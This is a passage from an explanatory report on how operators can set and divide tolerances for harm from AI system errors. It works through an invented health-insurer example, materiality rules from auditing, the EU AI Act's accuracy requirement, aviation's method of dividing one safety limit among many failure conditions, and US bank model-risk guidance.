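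About a third of the drafts had some problem, but only 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error rated 4 or 5. One mild error was an irrelevant remark about the patient's ability to use a computer. An error rated 4 was a false statement that the patient had diabetes.

Omissions were the most common error, but invented information was more often serious. Physicians found omissions in 64 drafts and rated 7 of those (11%) as serious. They found invented information in 41 drafts and rated 9 (22%) as serious. A hospital that counted errors without rating their severity would have ranked omissions as the bigger problem.

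The study also shows how a combined score can hide a grave error. Taylor and colleagues scored each draft out of 4, with one point for avoiding each of four kinds of error, and deducted 0.2 points per level of severity. A draft with a single level 5 error scores 3.0. A draft with three different kinds of error at level 2 scores 2.8, so it ranks lower even though none of its errors poses a risk of serious harm.

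If the 5.3% held for the whole pilot, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained a serious error. The estimate also depends on the share of these errors that physicians failed to catch, for which there is little evidence. The scribe's vendor had editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had signed 14.9% of those without changing a word. Multiplying 400 by 14.9% gives about 60 serious errors left in patients' records, but that is hardly better than a guess. The true number could be higher, because physicians may edit a draft's wording and still miss a wrong diagnosis, or lower, because the drafts they left unchanged may be the ones without errors.

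Another problem with asking physicians to rate their own notes is that the error rate is most likely to leave out the errors they failed to correct. A physician who overlooks a missing symptom when signing a note will probably overlook it again when filling in the survey. *AI Scribe Safety* (Sorin and Klang, 2026) notes that omissions are hard to detect because nothing in the note shows them, and that once a physician has signed an error, later notes, referrals and other AI tools may copy it. *Evaluating the Quality and Safety of Ambient Digital Scribe Platforms* (Anderson, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) avoided the problem of overlooked omissions by playing recordings of 14 simulated visits to five scribes and grading the notes against a list of what each should contain. That design doesn't show which errors a busy doctor would have caught.

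Few studies measure severity. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on AI summaries of medical text, cites a review of 30 studies, only one of which analysed the harm that errors might do to patients. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an exception, in which Asgari and colleagues checked 12,999 sentences from AI-written notes. They found invented content in 1.47% of the sentences and judged 44% of those inventions serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment. That comes to about one serious invention per 155 sentences, which can't be compared directly with the rate of one note in 19 because each note has many sentences.

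### Carrying a range for each factor through to the total

Like the press totals, the insurer's $3 million is weak because it multiplies single figures that nobody knows exactly. The remedy is to give each factor a range wide enough that it very probably contains the true value. The ranges below are invented, like the rest of the insurer's case.

| Factor | Middle estimate | Range | Contribution to the uncertainty |
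|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a year | 10 million | 9.5 to 10.5 million | Under 1% |
| Error rate | 0.5% | 0.4% to 0.625% | 7% |
| Share not caught | 60% | 40% to 90% | 24% |
| Average harm | $100 | $50 to $200 | 69% |

Multiplying all the low ends together gives about $760,000, and multiplying all the high ends gives $11.8 million. That range is wider than it needs to be, since it's unlikely that every estimate is too low at once. If the uncertainties are independent, they partly cancel, and the insurer can combine them as follows:

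1. Write each range as a multiple of the middle estimate. The average harm could be double or half of $100, so its multiple is 2. The others are 1.5 for the share not caught, 1.25 for the error rate and about 1.05 for the volume.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each multiple, which gives 0.69, 0.41, 0.22 and 0.05.
3. Square these, add them up and take the square root. The result is 0.83.
4. Turn that back into a multiple: e^0.83 is about 2.3.

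The total is therefore probably between $1.3 million ($3 million divided by 2.3) and $6.9 million ($3 million times 2.3). Each factor's contribution in the table is its square from step 3 as a share of the sum.

The shortcut fails if the factors are correlated. For instance, a surge in claims could raise the volume and also leave staff less time to catch mistakes. The insurer should then use a simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each factor, accounting for the correlations, and multiplies the values together. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the range for the total.

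With these figures, a better benchmark would barely narrow the range. Even if the insurer knew its error rate exactly, the range would still be $1.3 million to $6.7 million. If it followed up enough wrong denials to reduce the uncertainty in average harm from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.25, the range would narrow to between $1.8 million and $5.0 million.

Average harm will usually be the hardest factor for other operators to estimate too, because they can count uses in their own logs and test for errors, but harm happens later and elsewhere. The share of errors not caught tends to be the next hardest. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, the least experienced readers rated only 20% of the images correctly and the most experienced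 46%. The suggestions were simulated and the task was unlike checking claims, but the same wrong outputs could clearly do very different amounts of damage depending on who reviewed them.

Average harm is especially hard to estimate when a few errors cause most of it. If the insurer's $100 average came entirely from the 1% of denials that cost $10,000 each, a random sample of 100 uncorrected denials would have a 37% chance of including none of them, and the insurer might conclude that its errors were harmless. Since the insurer knows the amount of every claim it denied, it should follow up on the largest ones first and estimate their average harm separately.

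## Setting the overall tolerance

The insurer's system probably costs its members about $3 million a year. To decide whether that is too much, the insurer needs an overall tolerance, which is the largest total harm from errors it will accept in a year. Auditors have to choose a similar figure early in every audit, because it determines how closely they check the accounts.

### How auditors choose the figure

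Auditors usually pick a base, such as the company's pre-tax income, take a percentage of it, and then use their judgment. *The New Importance of Materiality* (Vorhies, 2005) describes the usual US calculation, in which the accountant starts with pre-tax income from continuing operations, adjusts it for unusual events and takes 5% of the result. If a company earned $100 million but $20 million of that came from an unexpected sale of a building, its normal income is $80 million and the threshold is $4 million.

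A company that barely breaks even has almost no income to take 5% of, so its auditors may prefer a percentage of revenue or total assets. Intent can also make an entry material, however far it falls below the threshold. Vorhies gave the example of a $10,000 entry that managers make because they need one more cent to meet an earnings target.

Outsiders rarely see the materiality thresholds that US auditors choose. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) uses thresholds obtained through the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the audits of listed companies. The data cover 4,284 annual audits of 2,150 clients between 2005 and 2015. The most common benchmark was 5% of pre-tax income, but the thresholds varied substantially around it. Auditors used different bases, adjusted them differently and applied different percentages.

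Differences in income, revenue and assets explained about 90% of the variation in the dollar thresholds. Two auditors with the same client could still often choose quite different figures, because large companies are thousands of times the size of small ones and that range alone would explain most of the variation. Research published by the AASB, Australia's accounting standard-setter, describes companies and auditors as applying percentages in a largely mechanical way. The US thresholds don't fit any single mechanical rule, but it's impossible to tell from the figures how much thought went into each one.

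Choudhary and colleagues also compared strict thresholds with loose ones, near the top of the normal range for a company of that kind. Audits with looser thresholds took fewer hours and cost less, and the auditors proposed smaller corrections. In extreme cases, the companies were also more likely to restate their accounts later, correcting figures they had already published.

This is a correlation, and an auditor who sets a loose threshold may be careless in other ways too. The inspectors had also picked audits they thought were risky. Choudhary and colleagues checked for bias from this and found little cause for concern, but could not rule it out. Still, the pattern is a warning for anyone who sets a tolerance for an AI system, because a looser tolerance makes testing cheaper and the consequences may only become apparent years later.

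### Whose interests the threshold protects

An auditor's threshold protects people who rely on a report, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Comparing Auditors’ and Users’ Materiality Judgments* (2023) points out that auditors have to predict what those people will find important. The insurer's members, by contrast, may never see a report on the system's accuracy, but a wrong denial still costs them money.

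If the insurer earned $200 million before tax, the 5% rule would give a threshold of $10 million, and the $3 million that members lose would be immaterial to its investors. Investors might even gain, since the insurer keeps money it owed to a member every time it wrongly denies a claim. An AI operator can therefore copy the auditor's procedure, but it has to base the tolerance on harm to the people the system makes decisions about instead of on pre-tax profit.

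Accountants have met this problem when checking non-financial reports, such as those on pollution or workplace injuries. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards are used in many countries, discussed it in draft guidance on ISAE 3000, its general standard for such work. The guidance, *Materiality framework* (2018), accepted that a report's intended users may include people who never read it but whom the company affects, and that another organisation may represent them. A regulator or a patients' group could represent the insurer's members.

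The draft still left individuals out. In its example of a state-run hospital that reports on its clinical performance, the intended users might be the government and the general public. A cancer patient who wants to know whether the hospital can treat them would not be an intended user.

ISSA 5000, a newer IAASB standard, covers checks on sustainability reports for periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Some reporting rules require "double materiality", which means a company must consider both how an issue affects its finances and how the company affects people and the environment. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISSA 5000 General Requirements for Sustainability Assurance Engagements* (2025), the local edition of the standard, anyone checking such a report must take both into account and would ordinarily use the lower of the two thresholds for any figure. If the insurer's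 threshold were $10 million for investors and $2 million for members, the checker would ordinarily use $2 million.

Both documents also provide for several thresholds instead of one. The IAASB's draft says that a checker will often be unable to set an overall threshold or add up the misstatements, because the figures in a non-financial report have no common unit. ISSA 5000 tells checkers to consider materiality separately for different disclosures. Readers may tolerate less error in information about drug safety than about recycling harmless waste, because mistakes about drugs can do more damage. The standard also lists both the number of people affected and the severity of the effect as factors, since a hazardous waste spill may affect only a few people but seriously damage the environment.

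Percentages remain the usual starting point for numerical disclosures, but the IAASB's draft noted that they may not suit very small numbers, such as deaths. A 5% threshold would let a company with 100 deaths leave out five. The insurer already has a separate limit for each grade of harm, and it should investigate every death instead of accepting a percentage of them.

The accountants' approach still has a gap, because both documents address only errors in a report. If the insurer published an accurate count of its 50,000 wrong denials, the report would contain no misstatement, but members would be no better off.

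### A fixed amount, human performance or the cost of prevention

The insurer needs some basis for its figure. It could choose a fixed amount of harm, match the human error rate, compare the system with having no system, or look at the cost of preventing one more error.

A fixed limit on harm has the advantage that anyone can challenge it. They can ask whether members should have to lose $2 million a year to mistakes, and the answer doesn't depend on how well some other system performs. But no natural line separates $2 million from $3 million, so the operator has to defend the amount some other way. A fixed limit also doesn't account for the system's benefits. Members might accept a few more errors from a system that pays most claims in minutes instead of weeks.

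The human error rate is easier to explain, and operators can often measure it because their own staff used to do the work. Using it as the limit also guards against replacing people with something worse. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) shows that this limit leaves many questions open, including whether to compare the system with an average human or the best one, and whether the system must do better on every measure or only some.

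Their example is AI that detects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. If the AI replaces the yearly check-ups that dermatologists give to high-risk patients, it should outperform dermatologists. If it only adds to what general practitioners already do for everyone else, a lower standard may be enough. One reason they mention for demanding more of an AI system than of a person is that its decisions may be harder to contest.

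Human performance may also be bad. Suppose the insurer's claims staff used to wrongly deny 1% of claims. A system that matched them would issue 100,000 wrong denials a year, twice as many as the present system. If 60% of those stayed uncorrected, members would lose $6 million.

A different kind of limit is based on the cost of preventing one more error. The operator keeps spending on prevention as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of harm. This directs money to where it does the most good, and the limit allows fewer errors as prevention gets cheaper.

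However, the party that pays to prevent errors is often not the party they harm. A wrong denial costs the member $100 but saves the insurer $100, so an insurer that counted only its own money would never pay to prevent one. This approach works only if the insurer counts its members' losses as its own. It also requires putting a dollar value on injuries and deaths, which the insurer avoided doing by keeping its totals separate.

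### What a comparison with doing nothing hides

The medical benchmark NOHARM shows why comparing an AI system with no system is both appealing and dangerous. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built the benchmark from 100 cases in which a primary care doctor had asked a specialist for written advice. For each case, three physicians rated a long list of possible actions by how much harm would result from taking an unsuitable action or omitting a suitable one.

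Depending on the model, the AI's advice could have led to severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The figure was 37% for an imaginary adviser who always recommended doing nothing. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that anyone worried about harm from AI advice should compare it with the harm from the alternatives, since specialists are scarce and patients can suffer while they wait.

A tolerance of 37% would be far too high. A hospital that adopted it would accept a model whose advice could do severe harm in more than a third of cases.

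The comparison of overall percentages also doesn't show how many patients the AI makes worse off. An adviser who recommends nothing can do harm only by omission, so the 37% is in effect the share of cases in which some omission could do severe harm. In the other 63%, doing nothing was safe by this measure, so any severe error there was a danger that the model had added. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the models' severe errors, but some of the rest may have affected patients who would have been safer with no advice.

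The 37% figure also depends heavily on the choice of cases. In each one, a doctor had already decided that the problem needed a specialist, and reviewers had picked the case partly for its clinical significance. Doing nothing would look much safer in routine check-ups and much worse in emergencies, and most of these cases were not emergencies.

The models' figures could be too high or too low. The automated grader often marked an action as missing when the model had only implied it, which makes the models look worse. But an error counted as severe only if all three physicians rated it severe, and the ratings left out financial harm, such as the cost of an unnecessary test. The ratings also measured the harm that could result if a doctor followed the advice as a complete plan, but a doctor might well notice what was missing.

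Most importantly, the real alternative to an AI system is rarely doing nothing. Patients would normally see a doctor who uses ordinary reference sources, or wait for a specialist. Wu and colleagues also ran a randomized study of 101 generalist physicians, who made better plans with AI help than with conventional resources but scored below many of the AI systems working alone. A hospital would learn more from that comparison than from the 37%. With no system and no staff, the insurer would pay no claims, so almost any error rate would look good by comparison.

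### Why the insurer chooses $2 million

The insurer sets its tolerance for members' financial losses at $2 million a year. At $100 each, that allows 20,000 uncorrected denials, or 0.2% of its 10 million claims. Its reasons, which are as invented as the rest of the case, draw on several of the possible anchors:

| Anchor | Limit on members' losses | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of harm | $2 million | Members consider the risk to each of them acceptable |
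| Human error rate | $6 million | Staff wrongly denied 1% of claims, and 60% of those errors stayed uncorrected |
| No system | Almost any amount | Nobody would receive a payment |
| Cost of prevention | $2 million | Preventing further errors would cost more than the harm they do |

The insurer asked a panel of members what risk they would accept. If 0.2% of claims end in an uncorrected denial, a member who files five claims a year has about a 1% chance each year of having one. The panel thought this risk reasonable in return for quicker decisions when the typical loss is $100, but not for denials that delay urgent care, which have a separate limit.

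The insurer then considered having staff review the 100,000 denials about which the system was least certain, at $5 each, or $500,000. This would catch 10,000 errors that were going uncorrected, at $50 per error, half of what each one cost a member. Reviewing the next 200,000 denials would cost $1 million and catch only 5,000 more errors, at $200 each. The insurer therefore reviewed only the first group, which reduced the number of uncorrected errors from 30,000 to 20,000.

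The insurer ignores the comparison with having no system and treats the human error rate only as a minimum standard. Members are better off than before, since $2 million is a third of what the staff's errors would have cost.

The middle estimate of members' losses under the present system is $3 million, which exceeds the insurer's tolerance of $2 million. The range runs from $1.3 million to $6.9 million, so the true figure could be within the tolerance. But if that range covers 95% of the possibilities and the uncertainty is roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the chance that losses exceed $2 million is about 83%.

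If the average harm stays at $100, the insurer can reduce uncorrected denials to 20,000 by using the extra review to catch 60% of its 50,000 wrong denials instead of 40%. Alternatively, it could keep catching 40% and improve the system until it makes about 33,000 wrong denials, an error rate of 0.33%.

The tolerance doesn't entitle the insurer to leave known errors uncorrected. If managers discovered a fault that wrongly denied 500 claims and kept it because it saved $50,000, the loss would be far below $2 million, but keeping the fault would still be unacceptable for the same reason as the $10,000 entry in Vorhies's example.

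### Why a rate and a total set different limits

At 10 million claims a year and $100 per error, limiting the error rate to 0.2% is the same as limiting members' annual losses to $2 million. The two limits differ as soon as either number changes. If the volume doubled, a 0.2% limit would allow $4 million in losses. It would also allow $4 million if the average loss rose to $200, perhaps because the insurer began using the system for hospital bills, and the error rate would not show the change.

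A total can also be too lenient. If the insurer shrank to 1 million claims a year, a total of $2 million would allow 20,000 uncorrected denials, or 2% of claims. Each member would then face ten times the risk that the panel accepted. The insurer should therefore set both a total, to limit the harm to members as a group, and a rate, to limit the risk to each member, and treat the system as failing if it exceeds either one.

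### Fixing the threshold before seeing the results

An operator who already knows how a system performs will be tempted to choose a tolerance that it passes. Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, propose a way to prevent this and describe a pilot in a global bank. Before anyone sees the results, the manager who wants to use the system meets the owner of the model, the bank's risk staff and the person leading the evaluation. They go through five steps:

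1. For each measure, they describe the concrete harm that a failure would do. A measure with no material harm gets no threshold.
2. They set an outer threshold, the point at which the remaining risk becomes unacceptable given the checks already in place.
3. They set a stricter inner threshold, at which the risk staff would accept lighter checks. The gap between the thresholds should be at least as large as the expected sampling error.
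4. They fix the weights for ranking competing systems, along with at least one alternative set of weights.
5. They sign the document, and record any change made after the results are known as a deviation.

The bank rejects a system that misses any outer threshold. If a system meets every outer threshold but misses an inner one, the bank may use it with extra checks and a commitment to improve by a set date. The bank judges each measure by the pessimistic end of its margin of error, and a good result on one measure can't make up for a bad result on another.

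Writing the thresholds down exposed several mistakes in the pilot. The "stricter" limit on irrelevant sentences was 55% and the looser one 50%, so somebody had swapped them. The design also had the model grade its own hallucinations.

The pilot also shows that an early threshold can be lenient. Two models drafting sections of credit memos captured 99% and 96% of the elements that experts considered essential. The inner threshold was just over 55%, so a model that left out four in ten of those elements could have passed. One model narrowly missed a different threshold, scoring 80% when it needed more than 80%. The bank had not recorded its sample sizes, and Ali and colleagues acknowledge that such a narrow miss is meaningless without a margin of error.

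Everyone at the meeting represents the bank, which may be good enough for an internal memo. But an insurer that followed the protocol exactly would set its members' tolerance without any members present. The insurer should add someone to represent them, as the IAASB's draft suggests for people who never read a report.

The bank's thresholds are also rates, so they stay the same whether it drafts a hundred memos or a million. Ali and colleagues account for volume in a separate calculation of the system's annual value, which estimates the losses from errors in much the same way that the insurer reached $3 million.

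They also suspect that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors as errors become rarer, though they haven't tested this yet. If the insurer cut its wrong denials to about 33,000 but then caught only 30% of them, around 23,000 would stay uncorrected and members would lose $2.3 million. The insurer would exceed its tolerance even though it had improved the system as much as it had planned.

The insurer already knew about the $3 million when it chose its $2 million tolerance, which breaks the protocol's main rule, though at least it didn't choose a figure that its system meets. From now on it should change the figure only for reasons that would have mattered at the start. Similarly, under ISSA 5000 a checker revises a threshold after learning something that would have led to a different one initially. Evidence that most of the losses fall on poor members would be a good reason to revise the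 tolerance, but difficulty meeting it would not.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, which can significantly affect people's health, safety or rights, to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". Accuracy here means how well a system does its intended job, not just its share of right answers. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues illustrate the difference with a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population.

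The Act doesn't give a number for "appropriate". *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that the right level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, guideline or court ruling that clarifies this level. They predict that prEN 18229-2, a draft European standard on accuracy, will mostly cover procedure and leave the level to developers. Developers must document and justify the measures they used, and state the expected accuracy overall and for relevant groups of people.

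Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think uniform thresholds could not work across uses as different as education and policing. They are probably right, but they admit that the open wording leaves room for bad choices. A developer could pick a threshold that its system already meets and write a justification afterwards. Setting the threshold in advance, as in *EnterpriseVal*, would make this harder, and regulators could ask for the signed and dated document.

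The required accuracy figures are also rates. A developer that sells the same claims system to ten insurers can state that it is 99.5% accurate without knowing how many claims each insurer will put through it. Only the insurers can turn that rate into a total, so they would have to set a limit like the $2 million themselves.

Companies still have about a year to prepare. The duties for standalone high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 under Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted in July 2026, as Ali and colleagues note. Standalone systems are those the Act lists by use, not AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical scanners. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues gave August 2027 as the start of enforcement, before the EU amended the timetable.

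## Dividing the tolerance among the parts of a system

The insurer's $2 million tolerance covers every claim its system decides in a year, but different teams may test different parts of the system. Suppose the claims fall into four types of equal size: doctor's visits, laboratory tests, scans and prescriptions. Each team needs to know how much loss it can accept in its own part.

Holding every part to the full $2 million limit doesn't work. The system now costs members about $3 million a year. If the losses fall evenly on the four types, each accounts for $750,000, and all four teams would report that their part was well within the limit even though the total is $1 million over it.

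### Leaving room for errors that nobody finds

In auditing, the FRC's *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), the British edition of the international standard on materiality, defines aggregation risk as the probability that uncorrected and undetected misstatements together exceed materiality for the accounts as a whole. According to the FRC, an auditor who plans only to find individually material misstatements overlooks the combined effect of smaller ones and "leaves no margin for possible undetected misstatements".

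Auditors deal with both problems by planning their tests around performance materiality, an amount below overall materiality that reduces aggregation risk to an appropriately low level. The standard doesn't set a percentage, so auditors use their judgment, based on what they know about the company and the errors found in earlier audits. A company with a history of unexpected errors needs a wider margin between the two amounts.

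The insurer sets its own version, the working tolerance, at 75% of the overall tolerance, which is $1.5 million, or 15,000 uncorrected denials (0.15% of its claims). The other $500,000 is for errors that its tests miss, such as a wrong denial that the checker also thinks is right.

With this margin, the insurer's plan for extra staff review no longer passes, because it would bring members' losses down only to $2 million. Reviewing still more denials would cost more than it saved, so the insurer would do better to improve the model. If checks still caught 60% of errors, the system could make at most 37,500 wrong denials a year, so its error rate would have to fall from 0.5% to 0.375%.

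### How auditors set limits for the parts of a group

Auditors also have to divide a tolerance when a company has many subsidiaries or branches. The IAASB's *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022) calls each part a component and requires the auditor in charge of the group to set a limit, called performance materiality, for every component tested separately. Each component's limit must be lower than the group's.

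Testing parts separately gives an auditor more chances to miss something. If auditors accept a 5% chance of missing a material misstatement in each of five components, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95^5, or about 23%, as calculated in Journal of Accountancy's *Component Materiality for Group Audits* (2008). For the insurer's four claim types, with the same 5% risk in each, it would be about 19%.

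The IAASB expressly allows the component limits to add up to more than the group's limit. The limits should generally be lower when the auditor splits the group into more parts. They can be higher for a component that makes up most of the group. The auditor also considers what kinds of misstatement to expect in each component and what earlier audits found there.

None of this determines how large each component's limit should be. *Group Audits, Group-Level Controls, and Component Materiality* (Stewart and Kinney, 2013) noted that the standards of the time did not explain how to calculate component limits and that auditors used different methods. The revised standard still leaves the limits to professional judgment.

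An article in the Journal of Accountancy argued against giving each component only its proportional share of the tolerance, because auditors would then do far more work than necessary. Several components are unlikely to go wrong at once. With five components and a 5% chance of a miss in each, the chance of two or more misses is only about 2%, so the auditor need not plan for misses in all five. But this calculation assumes that a miss in one component doesn't make a miss in another more likely.

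### The strict rule and the square-root rule

How much error each part may have depends on how the errors combine. Errors in the same direction add up, so two subsidiaries that overstate profit by $3 million and $4 million overstate the group's profit by $7 million. To guarantee that the total stays within a limit, the strict rule requires the limits for the parts to add up to no more than that limit. With a working tolerance *W* and *n* equal parts, each part gets *W/n*.

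Errors that can run either way partly cancel. Let *x* and *y* be the errors in two subsidiaries' profits, positive for an overstatement and negative for an understatement. The square of the total error is:

(x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy

If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, *xy* is positive as often as it is negative and averages zero. The average squared total error is therefore the sum of the two errors' average squares, and the typical total error is the square root of that sum. Typical errors of $3 million and $4 million give a typical total error of $5 million, because 9 + 16 = 25.

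The same reasoning works for any number of parts. If *n* equal parts each have a typical error of L, the typical total is L × √n. If we set this total equal to the working tolerance W, each part gets W/√n, which is the square-root rule. With four parts, each gets half of W instead of a quarter.

The table shows what each approach would allow the insurer:

| Limit for each claim type | Dollars per type | Uncorrected denials per type | Share of that type's claims | Total if all four reach the limit |
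|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full working tolerance | $1,500,000 | 15,000 | 0.60% | $6 million |
| Square-root rule | $750,000 | 7,500 | 0.30% | $3 million |
| Strict rule | $375,000 | 3,750 | 0.15% | $1.5 million |

The present system would pass under the square-root rule because each type costs members $750,000, which is exactly the limit. However, the total is $3 million, twice the working tolerance.

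### Why the insurer needs the strict rule

The insurer's errors meet neither condition for the square-root rule. Every wrong denial costs a member money, so the losses can't cancel. The system also pays some claims it should have refused, but those payments don't help the members whose claims it wrongly denied.

The four types are also not independent, because the same model decides all of them. If an update makes the model apply policy exclusions too broadly, wrong denials could rise for visits, tests, scans and prescriptions in the same week.

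Separate models would justify somewhat higher limits, though not as high as $750,000. Suppose four unrelated models each decided one type, and annual losses in each type averaged $300,000 with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of $75,000. In a bad year, with losses two standard deviations above average, one type would cost $450,000. Bad years in different types would rarely coincide, so a total two standard deviations above its own average would be $1.5 million. The insurer could therefore allow $450,000 per type. If one model raised losses in all four types together, an equally bad year would cost $1.8 million.

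The strict rule fixes only the sum, so the insurer could give more of the tolerance to a type of claim in which errors are hard to prevent, though this too has a limit. If scans got $600,000, the system could wrongly deny 0.24% of scan claims without correction, which is more than the 0.2% risk that the panel of members accepted. Members who need many scans would bear most of that risk.

Strict limits also require more testing. Halving the error rate that a test has to rule out roughly doubles the number of claims to check, so the strict rule takes about twice as much work as the square-root rule and about four times as much as a single test of all the claims against $1.5 million.

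A single test may sometimes be enough. The IAASB allows auditors to treat several components as one population when their transactions share the same characteristics and risks and the same controls work consistently across them. Auditors can then often use the group's own limit. The insurer partly meets these conditions, since the same model decides every claim. But prescriptions and scans have different policy rules, and a pooled test could miss a fault in one of them if the other three claim types had few errors. The insurer could use the pooled test to judge the total and keep separate limits to decide which claim types need repair.

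### How aviation divided one limit by a hundred

Aircraft regulators have used strict division for decades. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US guidance on the safety of aircraft systems, traces its figures to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s British officials estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. They concluded that the systems in a new design should cause a severe accident less than once per 10 million flight hours.

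This limit applied to the whole aircraft, so engineers could not tell whether a design met it until they had analysed all the systems together. *AMJ 25.1309*, guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, avoids this problem by assuming, "arbitrarily", that an aircraft has about 100 possible failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely. Dividing one in 10 million by 100 gives each condition a limit of one in a billion flight hours. Engineers working on the brakes can check their design against this figure before the rudder has been analysed.

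The division is safe even if the failure conditions are related, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. But it depends on the assumed number of conditions. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, all at the limit, could have three catastrophic failures in 10 million hours. The insurer can count its four claim types, but the developer of a general-purpose chatbot would have to guess how many ways it can cause serious harm.

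Independence matters more when engineers calculate the probability of a single failure condition. If two backup systems each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing during a flight, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both is one in 10 billion. If a single leak can disable both, the chance of losing both may be closer to one in 100,000. The FAA therefore tells manufacturers to study whether failures are independent, looking at causes such as fire, shared design errors and maintenance mistakes.

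Under the fail-safe approach, no single failure should be able to bring down the aircraft, however unlikely it is, so meeting the one-in-a-billion figure isn't enough. The insurer's model is a single point of failure for 10 million claims, so a sensible insurer would add a safeguard that doesn't rely on averages, such as an automatic halt when denials of any type suddenly jump.

The FAA adds that its figures are not goals for the accident rate and that a calculation is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen. The insurer can more easily check its calculations against experience, because it can measure a rate of 0.15% by sampling real denials, while one aircraft would have to fly continuously for over 100,000 years to log a billion hours.

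### What bank supervisors ask for

Large banks run many models at once, for purposes such as lending and fraud detection. In April 2026 the three main US bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of these models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it sound practice to assess model risk "both individually and in aggregate". Aggregate risk includes models' dependence on each other and their reliance on the same assumptions, data or methods. If a bank's lending and fraud models both use the same faulty income data, the bank has a bigger problem than either model's test results would suggest.

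Unlike the auditing standards, the guidance doesn't recommend setting an overall limit or explain how to divide one. It is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. Regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it, but they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions. *Model Risk Management* (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, explains that these systems are new and changing fast. If the insurer were a bank, the guidance would cover a conventional statistical model that scored claims but not a chatbot that read them.

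In November the OCC also published a framework for examining banks' use of those newer systems, *Super Intelligence* (2026), named after the Trump administration's term for AI. The framework may help banks connect AI risks to their wider risk management. The guidance for older models recommends adding up their risks, but the OCC states that in the new framework it is "not inferring any requirement to aggregate SI risk". The framework also doesn't require banks to set a separate limit for AI risk.

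There is a reasonable case for this. OCC treats AI as adding to existing risks, such as bad loans and breaches of consumer law, and expects banks to measure and control how much it adds to each. A customer loses the same $100 whether a person or an AI made the mistake, so a total that covers both may be more useful than one for AI alone. However, one faulty model could add a little to each of credit losses, compliance failures and fraud without looking serious in any of them. Banks can check for this voluntarily. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), lists concentrations among the topics that a bank's internal reports may cover.

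### When separate companies affect the same people

A group auditor can set limits for subsidiaries because it is responsible for the whole group, and an aircraft maker has to show that its whole aircraft is safe. No one has a similar responsibility for the combined errors of separate companies whose AI systems affect the same person. The insurer's member may also deal with a bank, a hospital's billing office, a landlord and an employer that all use AI. If ten such companies each gave that person a 1% chance of an uncorrected error every year, the yearly chance of at least one would be nearly 10%, assuming the errors were independent. Every company could be within its own tolerance even though no one had decided that 10% was acceptable.

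This objection is correct, and better arithmetic inside each company can't answer it. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) did report in October that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the wider risks. But a threat to the stability of banks is different from many small losses to the same customers.

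A regulator could start with a single industry, where the harms are similar and it already has authority. Suppose a state's health insurers decide 40 million claims a year with AI, and the regulator accepts $5 million in losses from wrong denials, or 12.5 cents per claim. The insurer, with 10 million of those claims, would be allowed $1.25 million in losses, less than the $2 million it chose for itself. For this to work, every insurer would have to report its uncorrected errors in the same way, using the same definition of a wrong denial.

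The regulator could act before it has complete figures. Like the officials who assumed 100 failure conditions, it could estimate next year's volume, set a provisional limit per claim and keep some of the total in reserve for new companies. It should also ask which insurers use the same model. IAASB lets a group auditor treat a service centre that several subsidiaries share as a separate component. Similarly, a regulator could test a widely used claims model once, at the vendor, and also check how each insurer uses it.

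Dividing a tolerance across industries would be much harder. The harms from a wrongly denied scan, a rejected rental application and a frozen bank account cannot be measured in a common unit, and different agencies supervise the companies responsible. Those agencies could still survey the same sample of households each year about the AI errors they had suffered. The survey would show whether errors were adding up for particular people, which no company can see from its own records, but it would not give any company a limit.

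## Testing whether a system stays within the tolerance

The insurer's working tolerance allows 15,000 uncorrected wrong denials a year, or 0.15% of its 10 million claims. Having staff recheck every claim would cost $50 million at $5 each, so the insurer has to estimate the rate from a sample. It randomly selects claims whose appeal deadline has passed, and a reviewer determines the right decision for each. A claim counts as an error if the system wrongly denied it and nobody corrected the mistake.

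Errors this rare often don't show up in a small test. If the true rate were exactly 0.15%, about 47% of random samples of 500 claims would contain no errors. A system right at the limit is therefore quite likely to get a perfect score, and a much worse one could too.

### What a clean test can rule out

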